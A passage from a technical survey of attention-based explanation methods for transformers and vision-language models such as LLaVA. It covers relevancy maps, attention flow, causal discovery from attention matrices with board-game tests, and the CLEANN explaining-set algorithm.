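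Cui and colleagues also tried explaining the difference between two answers' scores while keeping the negative products. To explain why the model wrote "yellow" rather than "purple" in the shirt example, the method gives 1.75 for the patch, −1.75 for "color" and 0.5 for the answer position. When they asked LXMERT "is there a zebra?", the zebra's regions favored "yes" and an elephant's regions favored "no". They found maps for a single answer's score much harder to interpret. They showed only a few examples, but the method suits the contrastive questions people tend to ask.

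*Generic Attention-model Explainability by Weighted Relevance Accumulation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses gradients to replace the even split between a position's old vector and its attention output. The method multiplies the vectors before and after attention by their gradients and uses the results to set the two proportions, α and β, which sum to 1. The update becomes R ← αR + βĀR, with the rows of Ā rescaled to sum to 1. In the paper's removal tests on a question-answering model, this outperformed rollout on images and the rules of Chefer and colleagues on text. However, the proportions are averages over the whole layer, so a patch and a word in the same layer get the same split even if attention changes one far more than the other.

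### Relevancy maps for LLaVA

Stan and colleagues adapted relevancy maps to LLaVA-v1.5-7b. Their tool, LVLM-Interpret, can pass relevancy through both the language model and the image encoder. For their case studies, they computed it only through the language model's self-attention layers, back to the model's input features. They arranged the image tokens' scores in a grid that matches the image and enlarged the grid to the image's full size.

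The map therefore scores image tokens, which may already contain information from elsewhere in the image. Each generated token needs its own map because it has its own score and gradients. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that, for decoders in general, combining gradients with attention improves on raw attention but still requires computing the attribution at every step.

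Stan and colleagues illustrate the maps with the garbage truck and the recolored shirt, using samples from a benchmark of images that are difficult for vision-language models. LLaVA's answer about the truck followed the wording of the question, and the text tokens had higher relevancy than the image tokens for the words "open" and "closed". Its answer about the shirt followed the image, and the image tokens had higher relevancy than the text tokens. Rewording the question about the original yellow shirt did not change the answer.

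In both cases, the map matches the results of the interventions. Comparing the two is the right kind of check, but two examples don't establish a success rate. To measure one, researchers would need to collect many images and questions, predict from the maps which answers would change with the wording, and count how often they were right.

Comparing image relevancy with text relevancy calls for care because Yuan and colleagues found that several attribution methods rank text too high when they score both kinds of token together. In one case, the model correctly counted two dogs, but two methods each ranked no image patch among their top ten tokens. Yuan and colleagues didn't test relevancy maps, so we don't know whether the truck example has the same bias. The shirt example does show that relevancy maps don't always favor text.

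### Corrected weights as flow capacities

Gradient correction also works with flow. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht build the usual layered network but compare three kinds of capacity, all averaged over heads: the attention weight (AF), the positive part of its gradient (GF), and the positive part of weight times gradient (AGF). The last is Chefer and colleagues' Ā.

The method computes one maximum flow from all positions in the top layer to all inputs. Because maximum flows are often not unique, two ways of setting up the same network can give different token scores. The method therefore adds a penalty, called a log barrier, that grows without limit as the flow on any edge approaches zero or the edge's full capacity. With the penalty, the problem has exactly one solution, and a smaller penalty brings the total flow closer to the maximum.

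Uniqueness makes the scores reproducible, but the barrier's choice among equally large flows is a mathematical convenience that corresponds to nothing in the transformer. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht also prove that the scores are Shapley values. But they again define the payoff for a group of tokens as the sum of the tokens' flows, so the proof adds no more support than the trivial version Metzger and colleagues described.

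Their experiments are more useful because they change the capacities while keeping the flow method the same. They masked the highest-scoring 10% to 90% of tokens in five text classification tasks and measured the average drop in the predicted label's probability, where a larger drop is better.

| Dataset | AF (attention) | GF (gradient) | AGF (both) | Best of 11 other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
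| SST2 | 0.371 | 0.412 | 0.427 | 0.405 |
| IMDB | 0.313 | 0.491 | 0.498 | 0.371 |
| Yelp | 0.398 | 0.396 | 0.429 | 0.443 |
| Amazon | 0.388 | 0.421 | 0.439 | 0.434 |
| AG News | 0.352 | 0.366 | 0.398 | 0.393 |

AGF beats AF on every dataset, and on IMDB its drop is more than 1.5 times as large. This is good evidence that gradients add something that attention weights lack. AGF's lead over other methods is small on Amazon and AG News, and it has no lead on Yelp. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht attribute the Yelp result to slang and typos in the reviews, but they did not test this explanation.

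All these models were encoders that classify text, so we can't infer from the results how well the method would work on a decoder with hundreds of image tokens. Flow's running time would also be a problem again with that many tokens.

### Comparisons on multimodal generation

Yuan and colleagues' comparison on Qwen3-VL-8B includes other methods that go beyond raw attention, though not the relevancy map. On MMStar, one of the problem sets, with image and text tokens ranked together, rollout scored 0.501 for recovery (higher is better) and 0.273 for removal (lower is better). AttnLRP, a form of relevance propagation for transformers, scored 0.529 and 0.219. HETA, which measures sensitivity through second derivatives, scored 0.489 and 0.245, which is worse than rollout at recovery but better at removal. Yuan and colleagues' own method scored 0.581 and 0.180.

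That method's joint ranking depends partly on blanking out tokens, which gives information that attention and gradients don't provide. The method blanks out all image tokens, then all text tokens, then both, and records how much the log-probability of the response drops each time. If the drops are 4, 6 and 8, the image's share is the average of what it adds alone (4) and what it adds on top of the text (8 − 6 = 2), which is 3, and the text's share is 5. The method then rescales the image scores so that the image and text totals have the same ratio as these shares.

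Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, compared two gradient-based methods with a search that tries out image regions and keeps those that most affect the answer. Neither gradient method uses attention weights, so the results are evidence about gradients in general. For LLaVA-1.5 answering questions about images, the gradient method LLaVA-CAM scored 0.776 when the researchers inserted regions in order of importance and 0.775 when they deleted them in that order. A random order should give equal scores, so LLaVA-CAM's ranking was hardly better than chance on this test. The other gradient method, iGOS++, scored 0.772 and 0.770, and the search scored 0.796 and 0.747.

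The search has an advantage because it optimizes almost the same quantity that the test measures, but the near-chance scores don't depend on the search. Chen and colleagues attribute those scores to gradients accumulating disturbances over long sequences and being sensitive to noise and to imbalance between modalities. The search was also slower, taking 253 seconds per explanation compared with 12 and 35 for the gradient methods.

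### Small changes and saturation

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, while people usually want to know what would happen if a patch were gone. In the simple example above, weight times gradient gives the patch a contribution of 0.75 to the score for "yellow". But if the patch's weight drops to zero, the softmax raises the other two weights to one third and two thirds. The score for "yellow" then falls by 0.92, from 0.25 to −0.67, and the score for "purple" rises to 1, so the answer changes. In a real model, later layers would also react to the removal.

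Gradients can also saturate, approaching zero where the output no longer responds to small changes. Suppose the shirt covers ten patches and any one of them is enough for the model to recognize yellow. A slight change in the attention to one patch does not change the score, so all ten get a relevancy near zero, although removing all of them would change the answer. If y is the probability p of "yellow" and not the score before the softmax, the gradient also shrinks as the model becomes more confident, because it contains the factor p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when p is 0.999.

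Huang and colleagues argue that multiplying gradients by the values themselves reduces saturation, since a large value indicates importance where the gradient is small. This can help when the gradient is small but not when it is zero, because the product is then also zero.

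## Reading the attention matrix as a causal structure

Rollout, flow and relevancy maps all score edges and treat those with high scores as important. Under the third view of attention graphs, an edge must also pass a test that takes the other tokens into account. Rohekar and colleagues, who proposed this view in 2023, argue that a large attention weight shows only that two tokens are related. The two may be related only through a third token, in which case a direct edge between them would be misleading. In the shirt example, the answer position might be related to the patch only through the word "color".

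### Dependence with and without the other tokens

Two variables are dependent if knowing one helps to predict the other. Among schoolchildren, shoe size and vocabulary are dependent, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. But among children of the same age, shoe size doesn't help to predict vocabulary, so the two are conditionally independent given age. A graph with an edge for every dependent pair would connect shoe size with vocabulary, whereas a causal graph connects each of them only with age.

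Knowing a third variable can also create a dependence between two others. Suppose a flat battery and an empty tank are unrelated faults, and either can stop a car from starting. Once we know a car won't start, finding fuel in the tank makes a flat battery more likely. Statisticians call this explaining away.

Rohekar and colleagues object that methods which read high attention as influence consider only pairwise dependence, and so ignore conditional independence and explaining away. In one of their examples, the text model BERT classified a movie review as negative. The position from which BERT predicts the class had high attention weights for several words, but their graph connected some of those words to it only indirectly. Stan and colleagues draw the same distinction for LLaVA, saying that the attention values describe pairwise dependence and that a causal search on those values can identify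 conditional independence.

Rohekar and colleagues also wanted a graph for a single input. Standard causal discovery needs many samples from one causal process. Viewers, for example, may choose films for different reasons, so their combined data may not come from one process. Because a transformer computes a new attention matrix for every input, Rohekar and colleagues can build a separate graph for each viewer's history or each question about an image.

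### The structural causal model

Their argument starts from a structural causal model, which is a set of equations with one equation per variable:

Xᵢ ← fᵢ(Paᵢ, Uᵢ)

Paᵢ stands for the direct causes, or parents, of Xᵢ. Uᵢ is an unobserved outside influence that acts directly only on Xᵢ and is independent of the other outside influences. The arrow marks an assignment, so changing a cause changes Xᵢ, but setting Xᵢ directly does not change its causes. The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect.

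Rohekar and colleagues use the linear version, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus normally distributed noise:

X = GX + ΛU

G(i, j) is the weight with which Xⱼ directly affects Xᵢ, or zero if it has no direct effect. Λ is a diagonal matrix that scales the outside influences. A small model with the three positions of the shirt example, the patch (1), the word "color" (2) and the answer position (3), could be

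X₁ = U₁

X₂ = X₁ + U₂

X₃ = 0.5X₂ + U₃

The patch doesn't appear in the equation for the answer, so it has no direct effect on the answer. But raising U₁ by 1 raises X₁ and X₂ by 1 each, and therefore X₃ by 0.5.

Solving the matrix equation for X gives X = (I − G)⁻¹ΛU. If the numbering puts causes before effects, G has entries only below its diagonal, and

(I − G)⁻¹ = I + G + G² + … + Gⁿ⁻¹

The entries of G are effects along a single edge, those of G² are effects along two edges, and so on. Entry (i, j) of the sum is therefore the total effect of Xⱼ on Xᵢ over all directed paths, where each path contributes the product of its edge weights. For the small model, the rows of (I − G)⁻¹ are (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 1). In the last row, the first 0.5 is the effect of the patch on the answer through "color", 1 × 0.5, and the second is the direct effect of "color". The patch and the word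 have the same total effect on the answer, although only the word affects it directly.

Rollout also sums products along paths, but its paths run down through the layers, while the paths here run from token to token within one layer.

### The attention layer as a causal model

An attention layer computes Z = AV. Column j of V contains one number per token, the jth coordinate of that token's value vector, and the layer maps it to Zⱼ = AVⱼ. This has the same form as X = (I − G)⁻¹ΛU, where the fixed matrix (I − G)⁻¹Λ multiplies a vector U that also has one number per token. Rohekar and colleagues match the two equations term by term.

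| Attention layer | Structural causal model |
|---|---|
| Column of V | One draw of the outside influences U |
| Column of Z | The resulting values of the variables X |
| Attention matrix A | Total effects (I − G)⁻¹Λ |

On this analogy, a head with value vectors of length 64 supplies 64 draws from one causal model.

The next step is to compare covariances, which measure how far two variables vary together. In the causal model, the covariance matrix of X is

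C_X = (I − G)⁻¹Λ C_U ((I − G)⁻¹Λ)ᵀ

and in the attention layer the covariance matrix of a column of Z is

C_Z = A C_V Aᵀ

where C_U and C_V are the covariance matrices of the outside influences and of the value columns. Rohekar and colleagues treat the columns of V as independent projections of the layer's input and argue from the central limit theorem that C_V approaches the identity matrix. This would mean that the numbers in V are uncorrelated between tokens and have equal variance, a condition they argue for rather than measure. It leaves

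C_Z = AAᵀ

Setting C_Z equal to C_X completes the match. This removes the value vectors that the second view added to the attention weights, so the weights alone determine the covariances. Entry (i, j) of AAᵀ is the dot product of rows i and j of the attention matrix, so two tokens have a high covariance when they attend strongly to the same tokens.

For a real transformer, Rohekar and colleagues use A from the deepest layer and treat the context from the earlier layers as the outside influences. They argue that the feed-forward networks don't interfere with this because these networks don't mix tokens. Each head in the deepest layer gives its own graph. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (Wang, Wang and Huang, 2026) also recovers causal graphs, from transformers trained to forecast time series. But it uses gradient-based relevance and rejects raw attention as a causal signal because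 deep layers mix the tokens.

Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Causality for Large Language Models*, a survey, restate the derivation and conclude that self-attention captures causal relationships between input tokens. In the same survey, they write that attention tends to learn spurious correlations and can't infer causal relationships. Rohekar and colleagues' later account of the decoder version is more precise. It says that attention supports only the lowest rung of Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation", which is association, and that causal relations follow from these associations only under further assumptions. (The higher rungs are intervention and counterfactuals.)

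### Dividing each row in a decoder

The 2023 derivation was for BERT and similar encoders. Rohekar and colleagues adapted it to decoders in a paper presented in 2025. A decoder's mask makes A lower triangular, and with tokens in causal order (I − G)⁻¹ is lower triangular too. But (I − G)⁻¹ has ones on its diagonal, whereas the diagonal of A contains the weight that each token gives to itself. They therefore divide each row of A by its diagonal entry:

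D⁻¹A = (I − G)⁻¹

where D is the diagonal of A. The division cancels the denominator that the softmax introduced, so each entry becomes a token's attention to another token relative to its attention to itself.

The attention weights in the shirt example are (1, 0, 0), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.25, 0.25, 0.5). Dividing the second row by 0.5 and the third by 0.5 gives

| | from the shirt patch (1) | from "color" (2) | from the answer position (3) |
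|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt patch (1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "color" (2) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer position (3) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

This is the matrix of total effects from the small causal model above. The attention weights therefore correspond to those three equations, in which the patch affects "color" with weight 1 and "color" affects the answer with weight 0.5. The path through "color" accounts for all of the patch's total effect on the answer (1 × 0.5 = 0.5), so there is no direct edge from the patch to the answer.

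The attention layer itself passes a quarter of the patch's value vector directly to the answer position. An edge in this causal graph therefore describes the fitted causal model, which can lack an edge that is present in the network's computation.

The decoder version also changes what a node represents. Because a decoder predicts each token from the position before it, Rohekar and colleagues take the graph to describe the tokens the model outputs. On this reading, the node for "yellow" is the position that predicts that token.

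If the model included every relevant variable, one could invert D⁻¹A and read off G. But Rohekar and colleagues allow for hidden variables that influence several tokens, such as a viewer's intention behind several film choices. Because the matrix omits these variables, a nonzero entry in its inverse may reflect a hidden common cause rather than a direct effect. They therefore use the matrix only to test for independence, and use a search algorithm to infer the causal structure.

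### Correlation and partial correlation

Dividing each covariance by the standard deviations of the two variables gives their correlation:

ρᵢⱼ = C(i, j)/√(C(i, i)C(j, j))

The partial correlation is the correlation that is left after removing the linear effect of other variables. With one variable k held fixed, it is

ρᵢⱼ.ₖ = (ρᵢⱼ − ρᵢₖρⱼₖ)/√((1 − ρᵢₖ²)(1 − ρⱼₖ²))

and applying the formula repeatedly deals with larger sets. For normally distributed variables with linear relations, a partial correlation of zero means that the two variables are conditionally independent. This is why a matrix of pairwise correlations is enough for tests that involve many tokens.

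The shirt example gives these values:

| Pair | Correlation | Token held fixed | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch and "color" | 0.71 | Answer position | 0.63 |
| "color" and answer position | 0.58 | Patch | 0.45 |
| Patch and answer position | 0.41 | "color" | 0 |

The patch and the answer position have a correlation of 0.41. The product of their correlations with "color" is also 0.41 (0.71 × 0.58), so "color" accounts for all of it. The two correlations with "color" remain when the third token is held fixed.

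Using AAᵀ in place of the decoder version gives the same table. Dividing a row of A by a constant scales that token's standard deviation and its covariances by the same factor, so the factor cancels in the correlation. The division makes the comparison with (I − G)⁻¹ exact, but it can't change which tokens are judged independent. This matters for LLaVA because its language model is a decoder, yet Stan and colleagues applied the 2023 method to it.

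### Searching for the graph

Rohekar and colleagues turn these tests into a graph with an algorithm called iterative causal discovery (ICD). It is a constraint-based method, meaning it starts with all possible edges and uses independences to rule some out. *Iterative Causal Discovery in the Possible Presence of Latent Confounders* (Rohekar, Nisimov and colleagues, 2021) introduced ICD as a method for data of any kind.

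ICD begins with an edge between every pair of variables. In the first round it tests each pair without holding anything fixed and deletes the edge if the two are independent. In the second round it holds one neighbor of the pair fixed, and in round r + 1 it holds r variables fixed, all within r edges of one member of the pair. After each round it works out as many arrow directions as it can. It stops when no more sets of variables qualify for testing.

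Tests that hold few variables fixed are more reliable, and running them first removes many edges before the harder tests begin. In one example with seven variables, ICD and an older algorithm, FCI, both ran the tests with at most one variable held fixed. ICD then needed four more tests to find the last independence, while FCI needed 87 more to finish.

A test also needs a rule for when a correlation is close enough to zero to count as independence. In the decoder version, Rohekar and colleagues convert each partial correlation into a p-value with Fisher's z-transform and delete the edge if the p-value is at least 0.01. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this far from zero if the two tokens were independent, and it depends on the number of observations. If we count the 64 columns of a head's value matrix as observations, the correlation of 0.41 between patch and answer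 has a p-value of about 0.0007, so the search keeps the edge in the first round. In the second round, with "color" held fixed, the partial correlation is zero and the p-value is 1, so the search deletes the edge. It keeps the edge between "color" and the answer, although the answer position attends equally to both tokens.

Giving the patch more attention wouldn't necessarily keep its edge in the graph. If the answer position gave 0.3 to the patch and 0.2 to "color", the patch's partial correlation with the answer would be 0.14, with a p-value of about 0.27, so the search would still delete the patch's edge and keep the word's.

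The deletion depends on where "color" attends. If "color" attended only to itself and the answer position's weights stayed at 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, the patch's partial correlation with the answer would be 0.45, and the search would keep the edge between them. It would instead delete the edge between the patch and "color", because their correlation would be zero. Their partial correlation given the answer position would be −0.2, however, which is a case of explaining away.

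The attention that "color" gives to the patch raises the patch's rollout score above the word's, but it leads the causal search to remove the direct edge between the patch and the answer. The patch stays in the graph, two edges from the answer, so a search for an explanation can still reach it.

### Arrows and partial ancestral graphs

The deleted edges help determine the directions of the remaining ones. Suppose two unconnected variables are both connected to a third. If the two are independent when the third isn't held fixed, the third must be a common effect, and both arrows point to it. In the variation where "color" attends only to itself, the search would therefore draw arrows from the patch and "color" to the answer position. If the two become independent only when the third is held fixed, as in the original shirt example, the third can't be a common effect. Further rules use these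 results to direct other edges.

Usually several causal graphs fit the same independences and can't be distinguished by the tests. These graphs form an equivalence class. The search returns a partial ancestral graph, which represents the whole class and marks each end of an edge with an arrowhead, a tail or a circle.

| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X → Y | X is a cause of Y, directly or through hidden variables |
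| X ↔ Y | Neither causes the other, and a hidden variable influences both |
| X o→ Y | Y doesn't cause X, but the first mark could be a tail or an arrowhead |
| X o–o Y | The tests leave both ends undetermined |

For the original shirt example, the independence tests alone give patch o–o "color" o–o answer. This result fits a chain from the patch through "color" to the answer, the reverse chain, and a graph in which "color" causes both. In a decoder, a later token can't cause an earlier one, so the first edge must have an arrowhead at "color". Since "color" isn't a common effect of the patch and the answer, the second edge must run from "color" to the answer. The first edge remains ambiguous, because the patch might influence "color" or the two might share a hidden cause.

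Rohekar and colleagues also use the order to reduce the number of tests. Their algorithm removes the last token, recursively learns the graph of the remaining tokens, and then adds the last token back with an edge to every other token. Only the new edges need testing, because a later token can't cause an earlier one and so can't change which earlier tokens are connected. Similarly, the mask ensures that appending "yellow" to the sequence leaves the attention rows of all earlier tokens unchanged.

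### Theorem 1 and its assumptions

So far the graph describes a causal model that reproduces the covariances in an attention layer. Rohekar and colleagues make a larger claim, that the search also recovers the process that generated the input sequence. For a recommender, this process would be the viewer's own decisions. Their Theorem 1 depends on these conditions:

- Every sequence in the space from which the training data come was generated by a structural causal model, which may be a different one for each sequence.
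- Training gives the attention mechanism an output vector for each input token that represents the token uniquely. Rohekar and colleagues say that many training methods satisfy this, including BERT's, because they teach the network to predict each input token from the corresponding vector in the deepest layer.
- The causal Markov assumption holds: once its direct causes are known, a variable is independent of all others except its effects.
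- The faithfulness assumption holds: every independence in the data follows from the graph, and none comes from an accidental cancellation. A cancellation would occur if a patch raised the answer's value by 0.5 through "color" and lowered it by 0.5 directly.

Let s be a sequence from such a space and A its attention matrix in the deepest layer. The theorem is that a sound constraint-based algorithm that tests partial correlations computed from AAᵀ learns an equivalence class containing the causal graph that generated s. An algorithm is "sound" if it gives no wrong result when all its independence tests are correct.

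The proof has three steps. Each output vector uniquely represents one input token, so Rohekar and colleagues give the output vectors the same causal graph as the tokens. They then use the match between the attention layer and the causal model to obtain the covariances of the output vectors. Finally, they test these covariances with a sound algorithm to find the graph's equivalence class.

By a corollary, one can use the graph to reason about which tokens are conditionally independent even when it has no causal meaning.

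Rohekar and colleagues name two sources of error. The transformer may predict badly, which makes its attention matrix unreliable, and one wrong independence test can cause further mistakes in the search. They argue that the second source disappears if the transformer generalizes perfectly and the Markov and faithfulness assumptions hold, and they expect accuracy to improve as models train on more data. The theorem does not provide an estimate of how wrong the graph could be when a condition holds only approximately.

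### Tests on Othello and chess

Rohekar and colleagues used models that play board games to test whether attention matrices contain such structure. In Othello, players take turns placing discs, and each move must trap and flip at least one of the opponent's discs. A move can therefore be legal only because of certain earlier moves, and the rules show which ones.

Rohekar and colleagues illustrate this with the first four moves of a game. Black's opening move flips one disc, and White's reply flips another without depending on Black's move. The third move, by Black, is possible only because of the disc that the first move flipped. The fourth, by White, depends on the first two. The graph they recovered from the attention matrix has the same structure, with no edge between the first two moves, an arrow from the first to the third, and arrows from the first and second to the fourth.

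The Othello model comes from *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022). It has eight layers of eight heads, and Li and colleagues trained it to predict the next move in championship games without giving it the rules. On games it had not seen, 5.17% of its top predictions were illegal. Another version, which they trained on 20 million random games, had an error rate of only 0.01%, but a test that compares legal with illegal moves needs a model that makes some mistakes.

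The chess model came from Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Rohekar and colleagues say it was trained on about 2.9 million games, but this is the size of the whole database. Toshniwal and colleagues trained their models on at most 200,000 of those games.

For testing, Rohekar and colleagues generated sequences of random legal moves, usually 1,000 at a time. Both models had trained on games by people who were trying to win, so common patterns of good play would be less useful on these sequences. The Othello model's next move was legal 95% of the time on average, and 88% of the time after 15 moves.

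They then needed a way to measure how clearly an attention matrix contains a causal structure. They collected the p-values from all the independence tests in a search and split them at 0.01 into those that indicated independence and those that indicated dependence. The confidence score is

R = H_ind − H_dep

where H is the entropy of each group, a measure of how spread out its values are. If two tokens are truly independent, their p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so H_ind should be high. If tokens are clearly dependent, the p-values gather near zero, so H_dep should be low. A high R thus means that the tests separate the two groups well. It doesn't mean that the edges are correct, which would require comparing many graphs with the rules of the game.

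For Othello, they compared the average R of sequences that the model followed with a legal move and sequences that it followed with an illegal one. They repeated the comparison with different sets of tests to see whether conditional independence adds anything to pairwise relations.

| Independence tests used | Sequence lengths with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Pairs only, nothing held fixed | 20 |
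| Exactly one token held fixed | 17 |
| Both of the above | 17 and 20 |
| All tests needed for the graph | 15 to 22 |

With all tests, R was also higher for legal moves at every length Rohekar and colleagues examined, including those where the difference wasn't significant. This supports the claim that conditional independence adds information. But they trimmed the same 1,000 games to get each length, so the significant results from 15 to 22 moves aren't separate confirmations. Each test in the pairs-only case, which they describe as relying on raw attention, compares two whole rows of the attention matrix, so the experiment doesn't show how well a single attention weight would do.

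In both Othello and chess, the model was more likely to make a legal move when R was higher. Rohekar and colleagues conclude that the model generally fails to make a legal move when confidence in the structure is low. This wording is too strong for Othello, where most moves were legal even at the lengths where the model did worst.

In the last experiment, Rohekar and colleagues calculated R for each of the eight attention heads in the last layer on each of the 1,000 sequences, which gave 8,000 scores. They then switched off the heads with the lowest 10% to 90% of scores and had the model choose a move. The model made more legal moves this way than when they switched off the highest-scoring heads first. This is better evidence than the averages because it comes from changing the model and observing the result. It shows that heads with a high R contribute more to legal moves. But removing a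 whole head doesn't test any particular edge in its graph, and heads might score highly for a reason unrelated to causal structure, such as more sharply focused attention.

Overall, the evidence is an association between a confidence score and legal moves, in models far smaller than multimodal ones. The Othello sequences had at most 30 moves in the main comparison, while a single image can give LLaVA 576 tokens. Stan and colleagues note that multimodal models are "significantly larger" than those on which the method had been demonstrated, and they only postulate that LLaVA learns to represent causal structure. Repeating the board-game test on LLaVA would be difficult because no rules specify which patches of a photograph the word "yellow" should depend on.

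## Extracting an explanation of one answer token from the causal graph

A causal graph can cover many tokens, so explaining why the model wrote "yellow" requires choosing which of them to name. Rohekar and colleagues make this choice with an algorithm called CLEANN ("causal explanations from attention in neural networks"). It looks for an explaining set, a small set of input tokens whose removal changes the model's output. Intel Labs' *Causality Lab*, the group's public collection of code, lists both their 2023 paper and CLEAR, a 2022 method for recommender systems, as sources for the algorithm.

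CLEANN learns a graph from the model's attention weights and uses it to find candidate sets of tokens. It then removes each candidate set from the input and reruns the model to see whether the output changes, which is the only intervention in the method. Rohekar and colleagues carried out both steps for text and for film recommendations, but the published work on LLaVA reports only the graph.

### From a prediction to a tested set

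The algorithm works as follows:

1. Add the prediction to the input sequence, as if it were something the model had observed. Rohekar and colleagues call this abduction, meaning reasoning from an outcome back to what may have led to it.
2. Run the model on the extended sequence and take the attention matrix of the last layer.
3. Learn a causal graph from that matrix with the independence tests described above.
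4. Build a tree, with the prediction as its root, of the tokens that could have influenced it.
5. Starting with r = 1, list the sets of r tokens that the definitions below allow. Remove each set in turn from the original input, which doesn't contain the prediction, and run the model again.
6. Stop at the first set that changes the prediction, and return it with the new prediction. If no set of r tokens does so, continue with r + 1.

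If no set of any size works, the algorithm returns nothing. Rohekar and colleagues then recommend raising α, the significance level of the independence tests. A higher α leaves more edges in the graph, which gives the search more candidates.

The graph keeps the number of reruns manageable. LLaVA can receive 576 tokens from one image, and trying every set of up to three of them would take about 32 million reruns. If the graph narrows the choice to ten tokens, all connected directly to the answer, the search takes at most 175 reruns.

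### Potential-influence paths, trees and sets

The appendix to the 2023 paper defines which sets the algorithm may try. A path between the prediction A and a token Z is a potential-influence path, or PI-path, if for every three consecutive tokens U, V, W on it, both edges have an arrowhead at the middle token V and no edge connects U with W. A single edge has no middle token, so it is always a PI-path.

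The PI-tree for A has A as its root. It contains the branch A, V₁, …, Vₖ, Z exactly when the graph contains a PI-path through those tokens in that order.

A set E is a PI-set on A with respect to r if:

- E contains exactly r tokens.
- A PI-path connects each token in E to A, and all the tokens on that path, apart from A, are also in E.
- Every token in E comes before A in time.

The number r is therefore the size of the set, and it also limits how far the search can reach. A token three edges from the prediction can be in the set only if the two tokens in between are too, so it can't appear until r = 3.

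Rohekar and colleagues illustrate this with a viewer's film history. Suppose that film 2 directly influences the recommendation. Film 3 doesn't, but a hidden variable, such as the viewer's mood, influences both film 3 and the recommendation. Film 1 influences film 3. With a double-headed arrow for the hidden variable, the graph is

film 1 → film 3 ↔ recommendation ← film 2

Both edges at film 3 have an arrowhead there, and no edge connects film 1 with the recommendation, so the path from the recommendation through film 3 to film 1 is a PI-path. CLEANN first removes film 2 alone and film 3 alone. If neither changes the recommendation, it tries removing films 2 and 3 together, then films 1 and 3, and finally all three. The pair 2 and 3 comes before 1 and 3 because its films are closer to the recommendation on average. CLEANN never removes film 1 without film 3, so it tries at most five of the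 seven possible sets.

Film 1 qualifies because of explaining away. By itself, it carries no information about the recommendation. But if we know that the viewer watched film 3, film 1 helps us tell whether that choice came from film 1 or from the viewer's mood, which also affects the recommendation.

### What the arrowhead condition leaves out

The condition that admits film 1 excludes tokens that act through another token. In the shirt example, the chain is patch → "color" → answer. The first edge has an arrowhead at "color", but the second has its tail there, so the chain isn't a PI-path. A search that simply followed edges would reach the patch in two steps, but CLEANN's tree contains only the word "color". An undetermined mark, drawn as a circle, wouldn't meet the definition either, because the definition requires arrowheads.

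CLEANN would therefore run a single test on this example, removing the word "color" from the input. If the model still answered "yellow", the search would end without an explanation. Raising α wouldn't restore the patch, because its partial correlation with the answer is exactly zero, which gives a p-value of 1.

The explanation leaves the patch out because, in the fitted causal model, the patch carries no further information about the answer once "color" is held fixed. Removing the patch while keeping the word should therefore change nothing. But in the network itself, removing the patch would also remove what it passes directly to the answer position.

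Another problem is that the definition describes what happens when tokens are held fixed, while the algorithm removes them. Suppose an ideal model makes the best possible prediction from whatever input remains. In the chain, the patch is redundant only while "color" is known, so removing "color" makes the patch informative. The model might then still answer "yellow" using the patch, and removing both tokens, which CLEANN never tries, might be the only way to change its answer.

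The film example has the reverse problem. Once film 3 is gone, film 1 no longer helps to predict the recommendation, so removing both should have the same effect as removing film 3 alone, which CLEANN has already tried. Removing only film 1 could change the recommendation, but the definition doesn't allow that set. Rohekar and colleagues acknowledge that removing items alters the graph and can make other items independent of the prediction. They respond by trying progressively larger sets, but the definition still rules out sets such as film 1 alone.

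The arrowhead condition also affects what "causal explanation" can mean. Any token more than one edge from the prediction has to reach it through one of the prediction's neighbors, such as film 3, and the edge between that neighbor and the prediction has an arrowhead at the neighbor's end. In a partial ancestral graph, this arrowhead means that the neighbor doesn't cause the prediction. The prediction can't cause the neighbor either, because the neighbor came earlier, so a hidden variable must influence both.

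The explanation therefore includes film 3 as evidence of the viewer's mood. A recommender can use such evidence, so removing film 3 may well change its output. But the graph then describes what influenced the viewer, while the rerun measures what influenced the recommender, and a token can influence one without influencing the other.

### Set sizes for film reviews and recommendations

Rohekar and colleagues prefer small explaining sets for two reasons. People find it hard to understand how a large number of tokens work together, and a set shouldn't include tokens that contribute nothing to the prediction. Removing these tokens could also produce a misleading alternative prediction.

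The experiments compared CLEANN with two baselines from earlier research on recommenders. Pure-Attention uses the attention weights directly to build a set of tokens by hill climbing, a search that improves one solution step by step. Smart-Attention adds a token only if this narrows the gap between the scores of the original prediction and the runner-up.

In the first experiment, BERT classified film reviews from IMDB as positive or negative. The table gives the mean number of tokens in the explaining set, with the standard deviation in parentheses. Each row covers 25,000 reviews.

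| Review length (tokens) | CLEANN | Smart-Attention | Pure-Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.82 (1.71) | 3.62 (2.45) | 5.52 (4.34) |
| 30 | 3.48 (2.18) | 4.63 (3.11) | 8.88 (7.59) |
| 40 | 3.58 (1.83) | 6.03 (3.34) | 12.71 (10.30) |
| 60 | 3.53 (1.54) | 6.41 (4.74) | 13.14 (12.47) |

CLEANN's sets were the smallest on average at every review length, and the differences were statistically significant. Their average size barely changed from 30 tokens upwards, while Pure-Attention's sets grew to more than a fifth of a 60-token review. Rohekar and colleagues conclude that CLEANN keeps finding the few words that dominate the model's decision.

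CLEANN differs from the baselines both in using a causal graph and in trying every permitted set of one size before moving on to larger ones. This search order favors small sets wherever the candidates come from. A fairer comparison would run the same smallest-first search over the tokens with the highest attention weights. Rohekar and colleagues didn't include such a baseline, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the graph. They also don't report how often CLEANN found no set. Leaving out the reviews where it found none, or counting them as zero, would lower its average.

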